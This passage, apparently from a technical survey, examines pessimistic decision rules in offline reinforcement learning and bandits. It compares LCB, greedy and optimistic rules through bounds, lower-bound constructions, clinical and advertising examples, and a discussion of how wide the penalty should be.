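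Adding functions with values (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.45, 0.5) makes F complete, and the zero function then fails the test given enough data. The class that contained only the true function was also complete, so enlarging a class can break completeness as well as restore it. A larger neural network might therefore satisfy the assumptions less well than a smaller one, whereas in ordinary regression an analyst who suspects that a model is too simple can try a larger one.

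If the assumptions hold only approximately, the bound gains a term of order √(C × mean squared approximation error)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, this term is about 0.2 for any N. A class of reward functions that omits the true reward can also leave an error that does not vanish as N grows.

### A version that computers can run

Finding the policy with the highest J⁻(π) could mean checking every policy in Π. Xie and colleagues therefore propose pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round it finds the function f_t in F that minimizes

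f(s₀,π_t) + λE(f,π_t),

and then updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp( η f_t(s,a) ).

Actions with high pessimistic values gradually become more likely. After a set number of rounds, PSPI returns a mixture that picks one of its policies at random at the start of each episode.

The multiplier λ replaces the threshold ε. A smaller λ makes the method more pessimistic because it allows a worse fit to the data in exchange for a lower value. In a true Lagrangian method, λ would adjust until the chosen function met the constraint E ≤ ε. PSPI keeps λ fixed, so the Bellman error it allows varies across policies. As a result, f_t(s₀,π_t) need not be a lower bound on the policy's value, and can exceed it by up to λε when the true value function passes the test at ε.

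The theorem still links λ to a confidence level, by setting

λ = ( V_max / ((1 − γ)²ε²) )^{1/3}.

But this link is of little use for interpreting a λ chosen by hand. If |F||Π| = 10¹² and λ starts at the value corresponding to δ = 0.05, halving λ corresponds to a δ of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and doubling it gives about 20 million, which is not a probability. Ordinary adjustments to λ therefore correspond to values of δ far outside any range an analyst would consider.

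PSPI also has a weaker guarantee. The bound on its loss shrinks as N^{−1/5} in general and N^{−1/3} in linear problems, so halving it takes 32 or 8 times as much data, versus 4 times for the original rule. PSPI also requires completeness for every policy it might produce. With linear functions, each minimization is a quadratic problem that can be solved efficiently. With neural networks, the minimum inside E makes training difficult, and Jiang and Xie note that a practical implementation uses ordinary value updates, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies Bellman-consistent pessimism to learning from human preferences.

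### Sets of possible dynamics

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, avoid the completeness assumption by modelling the transitions instead of the values. Their method starts with a class M of candidate transition models and assumes only that M contains the true one. It keeps the models whose average log-likelihood is within about log(|M|/δ)/N of the highest, and then solves

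max over policies π of min over the remaining models P of the value of π under P.

Each model gives a value function that satisfies that model's own Bellman equation exactly. The learner can check the model directly against the recorded next states, so it does not need a second function to estimate the noise. Up to a constant, the loss relative to any policy π is at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) √( C log(|M|/δ) / N ).

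The size of Π does not appear in the guarantee, because the same set of models is used for every policy. The guarantee even holds for policies that use a patient's whole history. When the data do not cover the best policy overall, the best policy they do cover may be one of these.

The drawback is that M has to describe every feature of the next state, including details that don't affect reward. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that researchers usually consider this a stronger form of realizability. The general method can also require much more data. For finitely many states, its bound gives a sample size of order CS²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where ε is now the target loss. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, this sample size is 100,000 times the optimal order in the previous section.

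### The shape of the set

A confidence level does not determine which set to use. In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro study this choice for single decisions whose mean reward is φ(s,a)ᵀθ*, with d known features and an unknown vector θ*. Let θ̂ be the least-squares estimate and Σ the average of φφᵀ over the records. For each p ≥ 1, their set contains every θ with

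‖ Σ^{1/2}(θ − θ̂) ‖_p ≤ β/2, where β = d^{1/p} √( 8 log(d/δ) / N ).

The norm ‖v‖_p is (Σ|v_i|^p)^{1/p} for finite p, and ‖v‖_∞ is the largest |v_i|. The rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over the confidence set. The rule is Bellman-consistent pessimism when p = 2, and the LCB rule when p = ∞ and each state-action pair has its own feature.

Every set in the family contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ, and the loss is at most

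β ‖v‖_q, where v = Σ^{−1/2} E[ φ(s,π*(s)) ] and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose there are 100 features and v has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. Without the common factor √(8 log(d/δ)/N), the bound is 10 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞, so guarantees with the same δ can differ tenfold. If v instead has 100 entries of 0.1, both bounds are 10. The bound for p = ∞ is never larger than the others.

For each q, Li, Ma and Srebro consider the class of problems with ‖v‖_q ≤ Λ. They prove that, when Λ and N are large enough, there is a feature map for which no rule can have a worst-case loss below the order of d^{1/p}Λ/√N. The rule with the matching p achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The rule with p = ∞ is the only one in the family that achieves it for every q. It is adaptively minimax in this sense, since it can be used without knowing which class the problem belongs to. For the rule with p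 = 2, they construct a problem with ‖v‖₁ ≤ √(8d) on which its loss is about √d times the optimal order with probability at least 1/4.

This advantage depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the features leaves the problem and the p = 2 rule unchanged but can change ‖v‖₁ by a factor of up to √d. The classes also do not capture the faster rates that the LCB rule achieves when C* is near 1.

### When coverage and realizability are not enough

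An algorithm cannot simply drop the completeness assumption, because good coverage and realizability alone are not enough. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their construction, the first action leads either to a safe state with a known value or to one of many intermediate states. Only some of these intermediate states, called "planted", are reachable, but the dataset contains planted and unplanted states in a uniform mixture.

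| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X, with reward 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z, which the dataset never shows | 1/3 | 1 |

All other transitions from intermediate states lead to a state with no reward. In both versions, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from intermediate states lead to X and 3/8 lead to Z. A learner with only one record from each state therefore cannot distinguish the versions, although the safe choice is better in the first and the risky choice is better in the second. It would have to see the same states repeatedly, which is unlikely when there are many of them.

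Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^{1/3} records loses a constant fraction of the maximum value on at least one of these problems. This holds even though F contains only two functions, one of them is the true value function of every policy, and the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Completeness fails because the backup of the wrong function depends on which states are planted. A complete class would need a different function for each possible planted set, so the logarithm of its size would be of order S.

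The difficulty comes from including unreachable states, since a dataset limited to reachable ones would make the problem easy. A second theorem covers data that a mixture of policies could have collected. The required number of records is then at least of order

min{ S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32}, 2^{1/(1−γ)} }.

The exponential terms can be small in ordinary cases. At γ = 0.9, for example, the last one is only 1,024.

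Jiang and Xie treat the general question as settled and describe the additional assumptions that make learning possible. Such assumptions are needed even to choose between two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. One method rounds both functions' values and groups state-action pairs that have the same two rounded values. If values range up to 10 and the method rounds to the nearest 0.1, there are only about 10,000 groups, however many states there are. But the data must then cover the policy's path in the grouped problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) shows that the grouped problem's coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the original problem's coefficient is small. Recording complete episodes instead of separate transitions does not fix this.

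Another approach adds a class of functions for the ratio between a policy's visit frequencies and the data's. If this class contains the best policy's ratio and a second class contains that policy's value function, a regularized method can learn under single-policy coverage without completeness. The known guarantee for this method requires on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples for a loss of ε, so halving the guaranteed loss takes about 64 times as much data.

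## Whether minimax optimality singles out pessimism

Most of the guarantees so far are for pessimistic rules, and the lower bounds show that no other rule has a much better worst case. They leave open whether other rules do equally well. Xiao and colleagues prove that many do in bandits where the number of records of each arm is fixed. They study rules that pick the arm with the highest score

r̂(a) + α/√N(a).

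A negative α gives the LCB rule, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. A positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours arms with few records. Online learners favour such arms to gather information for later rounds, but an offline learner has no later rounds, so optimism looks like a strange choice.

### Fixed counts

Let N_min be the smallest count and let β = √(2 log(|A|/δ)), so that β/√N(a) is the half-width of a confidence interval. This is about twice the half-width used earlier, because Xiao and colleagues allow noisier rewards, such as normal ones with variance 1. The means still lie between 0 and 1. For any α from −β to β, they prove that the expected loss is at most

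12 √( log(|A|/δ) / N_min ), where δ solves δ = √( 32 log(|A|/δ) / N_min ).

To prove this, suppose the intervals hold. Then each sample mean is within β/√N_min of the true mean, and the adjustment moves the score by at most the same amount. Every score is therefore within 2β/√N_min of the true mean, so the arm with the highest score is at most 4β/√N_min worse than the best arm. This bound holds whether the adjustment raises or lowers the scores, and α can even differ from arm to arm.

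The matching lower bound says that no rule can have a worst-case loss below a constant times

max over m of √( max(1, log m) / N_(m) ),

where N_(m) is the mth smallest count. With m = 1 this is of order 1/√N_min. To prove that case, Xiao and colleagues compare two problems, much as Rashidinejad and colleagues did, with the least-recorded arm as the rare one. Every rule loses at least 1/(13√N_min) in one of the two. The log m appears when many arms have similarly low counts, since one of them is then likely to look good by chance.

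The arm with the fewest records therefore determines the worst case for every rule. Suppose a common arm has 10,000 records and a true mean of 0.5, and a rare arm has 4 records. The table gives the expected loss when the noise has variance 1 and δ = 0.05. "UCB" is the rule with α = β, which picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

| True mean of the rare arm | LCB | Greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
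| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.085 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.085 | 0.39 |

LCB almost never picks the rare arm and UCB almost always does, so each loses nearly the whole gap on one of the two problems. The greedy rule has the smallest worst case of the three, so a clinic that wanted to minimize its worst-case loss over these two problems would not use a penalty. The theorem does not reflect this difference because it is only a constant and a logarithmic factor.

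### What a bound on C* adds

The greedy rule is minimax optimal here, though it failed badly in the earlier construction where every poor arm had a single record, because the minimax risk differs between the two settings. With fixed counts and N_min = 1, the minimax risk is a constant, so a rule that loses a constant is optimal by definition, however many records the best arm has. Rashidinejad and colleagues considered only problems with a bounded C*, for which the minimax risk shrinks like √(C*/N), so the same constant loss counts as a failure.

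Bounding C* assumes that the best arm is well represented in the data. In the table, the rare arm supplies 4 of 10,004 records, so C* is about 2,500 if that arm is the best. Requiring C* ≤ 2 excludes the top row and leaves only the problem where LCB loses almost nothing. The case for pessimism thus depends on this assumption, which the minimax criterion does not itself provide. One could equally assume that every bad arm is well represented, which would favour optimism.

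Whether the assumed bound on C* is reasonable depends on who collected the data. If doctors mostly choose well, good treatments are common in their records. But a new drug that is better than all its predecessors has hardly any records at first, so the bound is false in that case. We can't check the bound from the dataset because, as Li and colleagues showed, no method can reliably estimate C* from it.

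Xiao and colleagues present their result as a challenge to earlier papers that called pessimism an optimal choice, including those of Buckman and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues. The theorems do not contradict each other. Jin and colleagues proved optimality for the ratio of the loss to the uncertainty along the best path, a criterion that already favours rules that do well when the data cover that path well.

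### Where each rule does well

The rules have the same worst case but behave very differently on individual problems. Xiao and colleagues bound the expected loss of each rule by δ plus the minimum over arms a of the following, where Δ(a) is again the gap between arm a and the best arm.

| Rule | Quantity to minimise over a |
|---|---|
| LCB | Δ(a) + 2β/√N(a) |
| Greedy | Δ(a) + β/√N(a) + the largest β/√N(j) among arms j worse than a |
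| UCB | Δ(a) + the largest 2β/√N(j) among arms j worse than a |

LCB needs many records of one good arm. UCB needs many records of every arm that is worse than some good arm, but none of the good arm. The greedy rule needs many records of both the good arm and the worse ones. Optimism therefore does better than pessimism when the data contain many records of the bad options and few of the good ones. If a hospital has thousands of records of each of nine mediocre treatments and five records of a better one, UCB picks the better one and LCB almost certainly does not.

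That condition is hard to meet when there are many arms. Xiao and colleagues choose m of k arms at random and give those arms unlimited records and every other arm one record. The LCB bound is then smaller than the UCB bound unless the chosen arms are exactly the m worst. The chance of that is 1 in 252 for ten arms and m = 5, and 1 in 2 for two arms and m = 1.

An algorithm with a smaller upper bound may not have a smaller actual loss, so they also ran simulations. The first set used 100 arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and means spaced 0.01 apart, up to 1. LCB had the smallest average loss over 500 runs when either the best or the tenth-best arm supplied 30% of the data and the other arms shared the rest equally. UCB had the smallest average loss when the best arm, or all ten of the best arms, had almost no samples.

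Another set of simulations varied the number of arms. With two arms and unequal counts, LCB and UCB were each the best rule on half of the problems. With more arms, a random half or quarter of the arms had 100 records each. The share of problems on which LCB beat both other rules rose quickly towards 1 as the number of arms grew.

Pessimism did well in these simulations even though the counts were unrelated to how good the arms were, which matters for the assumption behind C*. If a random ten of twenty arms are well recorded, the best of those ten is on average about the second best of all twenty, so a rule that stays with the recorded arms loses little. A rule that picks among the others has to rely on a few noisy rewards. With many arms, the data are therefore likely to cover a nearly best one by chance, and LCB does badly only if the behaviour policy systematically avoided good arms. With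 only two or three arms, the data can easily miss the good ones by chance.

### No rule is nearly best on every problem

In online bandits, theorists often want a rule to have a good worst case and also to do nearly as well on every problem as any reasonable rule could. Xiao and colleagues show that no such rule exists offline. They call a rule reasonable if its worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the minimax risk, and their benchmark for each problem is the smallest loss that any reasonable rule achieves on it. For every rule, the ratio of its loss to this benchmark is unbounded over problems as the counts grow.

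The proof uses two arms and a family of tilted rules, which pick arm 1 if

r̂(1) − r̂(2) ≥ t/√N_min.

A negative t favours arm 1 and a positive t favours arm 2. Moderate values of t are reasonable in the sense above, since the worst-case loss is at most (|t| + 2)/√N_min. Suppose arm 1 is better in one problem and arm 2 is better by the same amount in its mirror image. Tilting towards arm 1 then makes mistakes rarer in the first problem and more common in the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on testing between two hypotheses, no rule has a smaller maximum loss over the pair than the greedy rule. Any rule therefore does much worse on one of the problems than a rule tilted towards that problem's better arm.

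With 100 records of each arm and a gap of 0.14, the greedy rule errs about 16% of the time. A tilt with |t| = 1 reduces this to 4% if it is in the right direction and raises it to 39% if it is in the wrong one. When the counts are unequal, pessimism tilts towards the arm with more records and optimism towards the other, so neither can tilt the right way on both problems.

The unbounded ratio arises in problems with large gaps, where every reasonable rule is almost always right. With 100 records of each arm and a gap of 1, the greedy rule's loss is about 200 times that of the correctly tilted rule, but both losses are below one trillionth. The theorem therefore mainly rules out a certain definition of optimality, and the unbounded ratio poses little practical danger.

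### Changing the yardstick

Since neither criterion separates the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the loss on each problem by a measure of the problem's difficulty. This measure is the smallest error, among estimators with a near-optimal worst case, in estimating the best arm's mean when the estimator knows which arm is best. It is of order 1/√N(a*). They prove that the LCB rule's loss is at most of order √(log N) times this error on every problem with a given number of arms.

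The greedy and UCB rules have no such bound. When two arms have mean rewards 0.1 apart and the worse arm has only one record, the greedy rule loses at least 0.046 on average and UCB at least 0.05, even as the number of records for the better arm grows and the error in estimating its mean goes to zero.

This describes precisely what pessimism is good at, and Xiao and colleagues call it only a characterization. It is hard to read as an independent argument for pessimism. Dividing by 1/√N(a*) gives large losses less weight when the best arm has few observations and more weight when it has many, so the criterion already includes a weaker form of the assumption about C*. If we divided instead by the largest 1/√N(j) among the worse arms, UCB would be nearly optimal by the bounds above, and LCB would not.

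Comparing a rule with the behaviour policy gives pessimism an advantage without any promise about the best arm. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* shows that LCB falls short of the behaviour policy by at most about

√(2 log(|A|/δ)) × Σ √N(a) / N,

which is the average half-width of the intervals, weighted by how often the behaviour policy chose each arm. An arm with few records hardly affects this average. UCB can fall short by order 1/√N_min, because it may abandon a well-tested arm for one with a single record. For a hospital whose main concern is not to do worse than its current practice, this is probably the most persuasive of the arguments for pessimism.

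Xiao and colleagues also mention a justification from decision theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, acts as if maximizing the worst case over a set of probabilities. This result makes pessimism rational for people who already dislike uncertainty, but it does not show that everyone should dislike it.

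### Worst-case regret and relative return

As noted earlier, the LCB rule protects against a low return, not against a large regret. Jiang and Xie describe the alternative of minimising the largest regret over a set of possible worlds:

min over policies π of max over worlds P in the set of [ value of P's own best policy − value of π in P ].

Maximizing return and minimizing regret are usually the same thing, because the best value is a constant. Here the best value changes from world to world, so the two objectives can rank policies differently.

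Randomizing between two arms can reduce worst-case regret even when it lowers the guaranteed return. Suppose the intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.2 to 0.8 for arm 2. Choosing arm 1 risks a regret of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and choosing arm 2 risks the same, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Tossing a fair coin between them halves the worst-case expected regret to 0.2, because at most one of the arms is suboptimal, whatever their true values. The LCB rule still prefers arm 1 to the coin, because arm 1 guarantees an expected return of 0.4 and the coin guarantees only 0.3.

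Randomizing also helps in the earlier two-arm example, where the intervals were 0.553 to 0.647 for arm 1 and 0.502 to 0.798 for arm 2. The LCB choice, arm 1, could have a regret as high as 0.245, and the greedy choice, arm 2, as high as 0.145. Prescribing arm 1 to 37% of patients and arm 2 to the rest lowers the largest average regret to 0.091. A clinic can spread its risk this way across many patients, but randomizing a single irreversible decision improves only the expected regret.

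One can also maximize the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy. Jiang and Xie describe guarantees for this objective similar to those for worst-case return, provided the data cover the reference policy. If the set contains the true world, the learned policy is also never worse than the reference. Under this criterion, the clinic in the example keeps whichever arm it already uses, because the intervals overlap and any switch might make things worse. The same pair of intervals can therefore lead to arm 1, arm 2 or a mixture, depending on what the clinic wants to guarantee. Jiang and Xie treat the choice of objective as a question of preference, and advise judging each algorithm by the objective it was designed for.

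### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian learner minimises its expected loss under a prior distribution over the arms' means, rather than its worst-case loss. To do this, it updates the prior with the data and picks the arm with the highest posterior mean. The number of records matters because it determines how far the data move the estimate from the prior.

In the earlier example, one arm has 1,000 records averaging 0.60 and the other has 4 records averaging 0.75. If the rewards are successes or failures and each arm's prior carries as much weight as ten records averaging 0.5, the posterior means are 0.599 and 0.571. The Bayesian therefore picks the well-recorded arm, as the LCB rule does, but lowers the rare arm's estimate by only 0.18, whereas the LCB rule lowers it by 0.74. If its average stayed at 0.75, the rare arm would need about 7 records to be chosen, compared with 57 under the LCB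 rule. With a prior average of 0.7, the Bayesian would choose it with the 4 records it has.

The prior can therefore make the learner cautious or adventurous. A prior that Xiao and colleagues use in the proof of their lower bound shows both attitudes in one rule. Exactly one arm has mean g, all others have mean 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The Bayesian choice is the arm with the largest

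N(a) × ( r̂(a) − g/2 ).

Let g = 0.4. If one arm has 100 records averaging 0.3 and another has 4 averaging 0.5, the scores are 10 and 1.2, and the learner prefers the arm with 100 records despite its lower average. If the averages are instead 0.1 and 0.05, the scores are −10 and −0.6. The learner now prefers the arm with 4 records, again despite its lower average, because the data have nearly ruled out the other arm. No fixed α would produce both choices.

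The Bayesian approach makes the assumption about the data explicit, and its answer is only as good as the prior. If doctors tended to give better treatments more often, the prior could also account for that, and the treatment counts would be evidence of their quality. This would express the assumption behind C* as a degree of belief instead of a hard limit.

### Partial coverage without a penalty

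Some methods have guarantees under partial coverage although they never compute a lower bound. Uehara, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage*, give two. One of them charges the policy for departing from the behaviour policy π_b, with a temperature τ that sets the price. The best policy under this charge is

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) exp( q(s,a)/τ ),

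where q is a "soft" value function that takes the charge into account. The other method estimates the ordinary value function and acts greedily, but only among actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes.

To learn q, Uehara and colleagues minimise its average square on the data subject to its Bellman equation. They enforce this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which is also a function. The squared term singles out one solution, so they can bound the error in q as well as its Bellman error. The method needs one function class that contains q and another that contains the multiplier, but it does not need Bellman completeness, which was a major difficulty for confidence sets over functions.

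The soft method needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ records to guarantee a loss of ε, so halving the guaranteed loss takes 256 times as much data. The greedy version can need fewer if the best policy rarely reaches states where another action is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose that, under the best policy, the probability of reaching a state where some other action is within t of the best is at most (t/t₀)^p. The greedy version then needs on the order of 1/ε^(2 + 4/p) records, which is 1/ε⁶ for p = 1 and approaches 1/ε² if the best action is always better by a clear margin.

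Neither method can choose an action that the behaviour policy never takes, so both are cautious in this sense. In the soft method, the temperature acts as a penalty. With a single decision and the two arms above, the behaviour policy chose the rare arm 0.4% of the time. The soft policy chooses it about 2% of the time at τ = 0.1 and about 88% at τ = 0.02.

The greedy version has a guarantee under partial coverage, although it would pick the rare arm here. The guarantee's coverage coefficient is computed over the states that the best policy visits, and it compares the data with a policy that chooses uniformly among all the actions the behaviour policy ever takes. For these two arms it is 0.5/(4/1,004), or about 126, whereas C* is 1.004 if the common arm is best. The data may leave out many states, but in those the best policy visits, they have to cover every recorded action reasonably well.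 This excludes the situation where the greedy rule fails, so the result does not show that a learner can do without pessimism when it occurs.

### When the learner will act again

The case for pessimism also weakens if the learner can gather new data. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* studies a bandit learner that starts with N records and then acts for T rounds, observing each reward. The table gives the worst-case total regret relative to always playing the best arm, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

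| Rounds | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1/√N_min | 1/√N_min |
| T = N | N/√N_min | √(\|A\|N) |
| T much larger than N | T/√N_min | √(\|A\|T) |

With a single round, the problem is the same as the offline one, and the rules tie as before. With more rounds, LCB can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, because it never collects the records that would correct it. With ten arms, 10,000 records and N_min = 100, worst-case regret at T = 10,000 is of order 1,000 for LCB and 316 for UCB. At T = 1,000,000, it is of order 100,000 for LCB and about 3,200 for UCB. Over short horizons, however, UCB may spend most of its rounds on bad arms and do much worse than the behaviour policy.

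The paper's algorithm uses a budget to switch between UCB and LCB. It plays the UCB arm as long as a cautious estimate of its total reward stays above a benchmark set slightly below what LCB could guarantee at the start. Otherwise it plays the LCB arm, which rebuilds the budget. A tuning parameter κ sets the gap between the benchmark and LCB's guarantee. At κ = 0 the algorithm is LCB, and larger values bring it closer to UCB. When T is known in advance, its loss per round relative to the behaviour policy is at most about 1 + κ times LCB's bound. Its regret relative to the best arm is at most UCB's bound plus a term proportional to 1/κ.

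In one experiment, ten of twenty arms had 200 records each and a mean of 0.5, and the other ten had no records. When all the unrecorded arms had mean 0.25, LCB did better than UCB at both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one unrecorded arm had mean 0.75, LCB lost 0.25 per round relative to that arm. LCB was still ahead after 200 rounds because UCB had not finished exploring, but UCB was far ahead after 2,000. The budgeted algorithm, with κ = 0.2, performed between the two or close to the better one. Its theorem cannot explain this result, because at T = 200 it bounds the loss relative to the behaviour policy at about 0.44 per round, and no rule could lose more than 0.25.

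A test on advertising data gave similar results. The arms were models that predict which advertisement a user will click, and the offline records came from a model already in use. When a better model was available, LCB earned more clicks over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over 300,000. When the model in use was the best, LCB earned more clicks at both lengths, but its lead was smaller over 300,000 rounds.

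The environment may also change between collecting the data and acting. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) studies this case for MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in unknown parameters. Its learner keeps one estimate from new data only and another from old and new data together, and uses whichever is more reliable, given a known limit on how much the environment has changed. The regret bound is never worse than for learning from scratch, and is smaller when the old data are informative. In the offline phase, Zhang and Sinclair aim for accurate estimates instead of pessimistic ones, and their analysis and simulations suggest that this makes better use of the old data. Staying close to what worked in the old environment has limited value if the best policy in the new one is different.

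## How wide the penalty should be

The theorems express the caution of a pessimistic rule as a confidence level, but the level has little effect on the penalty. For a single decision, the LCB rule subtracts

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

from the sample mean of arm a. With two arms and 100 records of each, b is 0.136 at 90% confidence and 0.276 at 99.9999%. A failure probability 100,000 times smaller therefore costs only a doubling of the penalty. Quadrupling the data at 90% confidence halves it, to 0.068.

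The effect is weak because the chance that an average is off by more than b falls quickly as b grows. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that chance by a multiple of exp(−2Nb²), so doubling b raises the exponential to its fourth power.

### What the width depends on

The formula contains δ only in the ratio |A|/δ, so multiplying the number of arms by a thousand widens the penalty exactly as much as dividing δ by a thousand. Raising δ cannot make the penalty much narrower. Without more data, even δ = 1 gives 0.083, and halving the 0.136 would require δ = 1.6, which is not a probability. No confidence level gives the greedy rule's penalty of zero.

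The table compares the factors that affect the penalty. The first three rows use a baseline of two arms, 100 records and δ = 0.1. The next two rows cover the multiplier β in PEVI's penalty for linear MDPs, with a baseline of 10 features, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05.

| Change | Effect on the width |
|---|---|
| Records per arm, from 100 to 400 | × 0.5 |
| δ, from 0.1 to 0.000001 | × 2.0 |
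| Number of arms, from 2 to 2,000 | × 1.7 |
| Horizon H, from 10 to 20 | × 2.04 |
| Dimension d, from 10 to 20 | × 2.04 |
| Constant under the root, from 1/2 to 2,000 | × 63 |

In larger problems δ matters even less, because the logarithm also contains other large numbers. In the PEVI example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 raises β by only 27%. Choosing a better inequality can matter far more. Bernstein penalties, for example, replace the range of the values with their standard deviation.

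### The δ that minimises the bound

A smaller δ widens the penalty but makes it less likely that some interval misses the truth. Rashidinejad and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on expected regret,

2 √( C*L/N ) + 2δ, where L = log(2|A|/δ),

and set δ = 1/N, which is small enough for the rate they want to prove. They do not look for the δ that makes the bound smallest, but it is easy to find. Since L falls at rate 1/δ as δ grows, the derivative of the bound is zero when

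2 = √(C*/N) / (δ√L), which gives δ = √(C*/N) / (2√L).

L depends on δ, so solving the equation takes a few rounds of substitution. For N = 10,000 and two arms, the solution is about 0.4% when C* = 4 and 2.2% when C* = 100. δ should be larger when coverage is worse, because the width of the penalty then causes more loss, while the loss from a failed interval stays the same.

The bound is fairly flat near its minimum. With C* = 4, it is 0.113 at the best δ, 0.130 at δ = 1/N and 0.156 at δ = 0.000001. Setting δ too high is worse. At the conventional δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.184, and more than half of that comes from the 2δ term.

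The δ that minimises the bound need not minimise regret. The term 2δ counts the largest possible loss whenever an interval fails, but most failed intervals miss by a little and leave the choice of arm unchanged. Suppose that the better of two arms has 2,500 of the 10,000 records and that both arms give rewards of 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability. Depending on the gap between the arms' mean rewards, the LCB rule with the δ that minimises the bound loses up to about 0.008 on average, and the greedy rule loses up to about 0.002. The penalty is purely harmful in this example, because both arms have plenty of records and the better one has fewer. The formula for δ also requires C*, which the analyst does not know.

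### Near-expert data and the most-played arm

Even the order of magnitude of the best width depends on coverage. To see why, write the score of an arm as

r̂(a) − L′/√N(a).

The LCB rule has L′ = √(log(2|A|/δ)/2), which is 2.3 for two arms, N = 10,000 and δ = 1/N. At L′ = 0 the rule is greedy. As L′ grows without limit, the rewards stop mattering and the rule picks the arm with the most records, provided that arms with no records rank last.

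Picking the most-played arm is the method of counting records that does so well when C* is below 2. It can err only if the best arm's count happens to fall to N/2 or lower. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the probability of this with a Chernoff bound, which simplifies to

( 2√(C* − 1) / C* )^N.

For C* = 1.5 this is 0.003 with 100 records and about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ with 1,000. When C* is above 2, a worse arm can have more records than the best one, and the rule may pick it every time, no matter how large N is.

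Could one value of L′ do well in both situations? Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that none can, using two problems with two arms each. In the first, C* is 1.5, the better arm always pays 1/2, and the other pays 0 or 1 with a slightly lower mean. The expected loss of the rule is then at least of order

min( L′/N, 1/√N ) × exp(−32L′²).

In the second, C* is 6. The better arm pays 0 or 1 with mean 1/2, and the other always pays slightly less than 1/2. Now the loss is at least of order

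min( 1, L′/√N ).

In the first problem, the most-played arm's loss falls exponentially. Matching that rate requires L′ to grow as a power of N, because a logarithmic L′² makes exp(−32L′²) fall only as a power of N. But if L′ grows that fast, the loss in the second problem falls too slowly. With L′ = N^(1/4), that loss falls no faster than N^(−1/4), so 10,000 times as much data reduces it at most tenfold. A logarithmic L′² gives the right rate for C* ≥ 2, up to logarithms, but does not achieve the exponential rate in the first problem.

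The next table gives the expected loss in each problem at N = 10,000, for the gap between the arms that makes this loss largest. The calculation uses a normal approximation and fixes the counts at their expected values.

| L′ | First problem, C* = 1.5 | Second problem, C* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 2.3 (δ = 1/N) | 0.0001 | 0.017 |
| 10 (N^(1/4)) | about 10⁻¹² | 0.11 |
| 100 (N^(1/2)) | 0 | 0.50 |

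In absolute terms, too narrow a penalty loses at most 0.0015 in the first problem, while too wide a penalty loses up to 0.5 in the second. The greedy rule does well in both columns because each arm has more than 1,600 records, and neither problem includes the rarely recorded arms that make it fail. To get the third row's width from a confidence level, δ would have to be below 10⁻⁸⁶. Someone who thinks of δ as a tolerable risk of error would never choose a penalty that wide, even where the data are nearly expert and it works well.

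With two or more kinds of patient, the conflict disappears because the best achievable loss on near-expert data is only of order S/N. An error probability that falls as a power of N is small enough to match that rate, so a logarithmic width suffices. For sequential decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that pessimistic value iteration is also optimal over the whole range. They confirmed the dependence on C* in an example with three steps and two states per step.

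### Constants that come from proofs

The factor of 2,000 in the contextual penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues comes from a step of the proof that bounds the chance that a rarely recorded arm turns up unexpectedly often. The bound is a multiple of exp(−ℓ/200), where ℓ/N(s,a) is the quantity under the square root in the penalty. Setting ℓ = 2000 log(2S|A|N) makes the bound smaller than N⁻¹⁰, but the rate in the theorem falls no faster than 1/N, so a factor of 200 would have been enough for this step.

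With ten states, two arms and a nominal δ of 0.05, a Hoeffding bound this wide would have a δ of about 10^(−11,600), which is absurd as a confidence level.

The version for discounted MDPs multiplies a similar penalty by the largest possible value and splits the data into about log(N)/(1 − γ) groups. With γ = 0.9, ten states and two actions, a single state-action pair would need nearly eight million records before its penalty fell below 10, the largest value any policy can have. Rashidinejad and colleagues say the splitting only helps the analysis and is unnecessary in practice.

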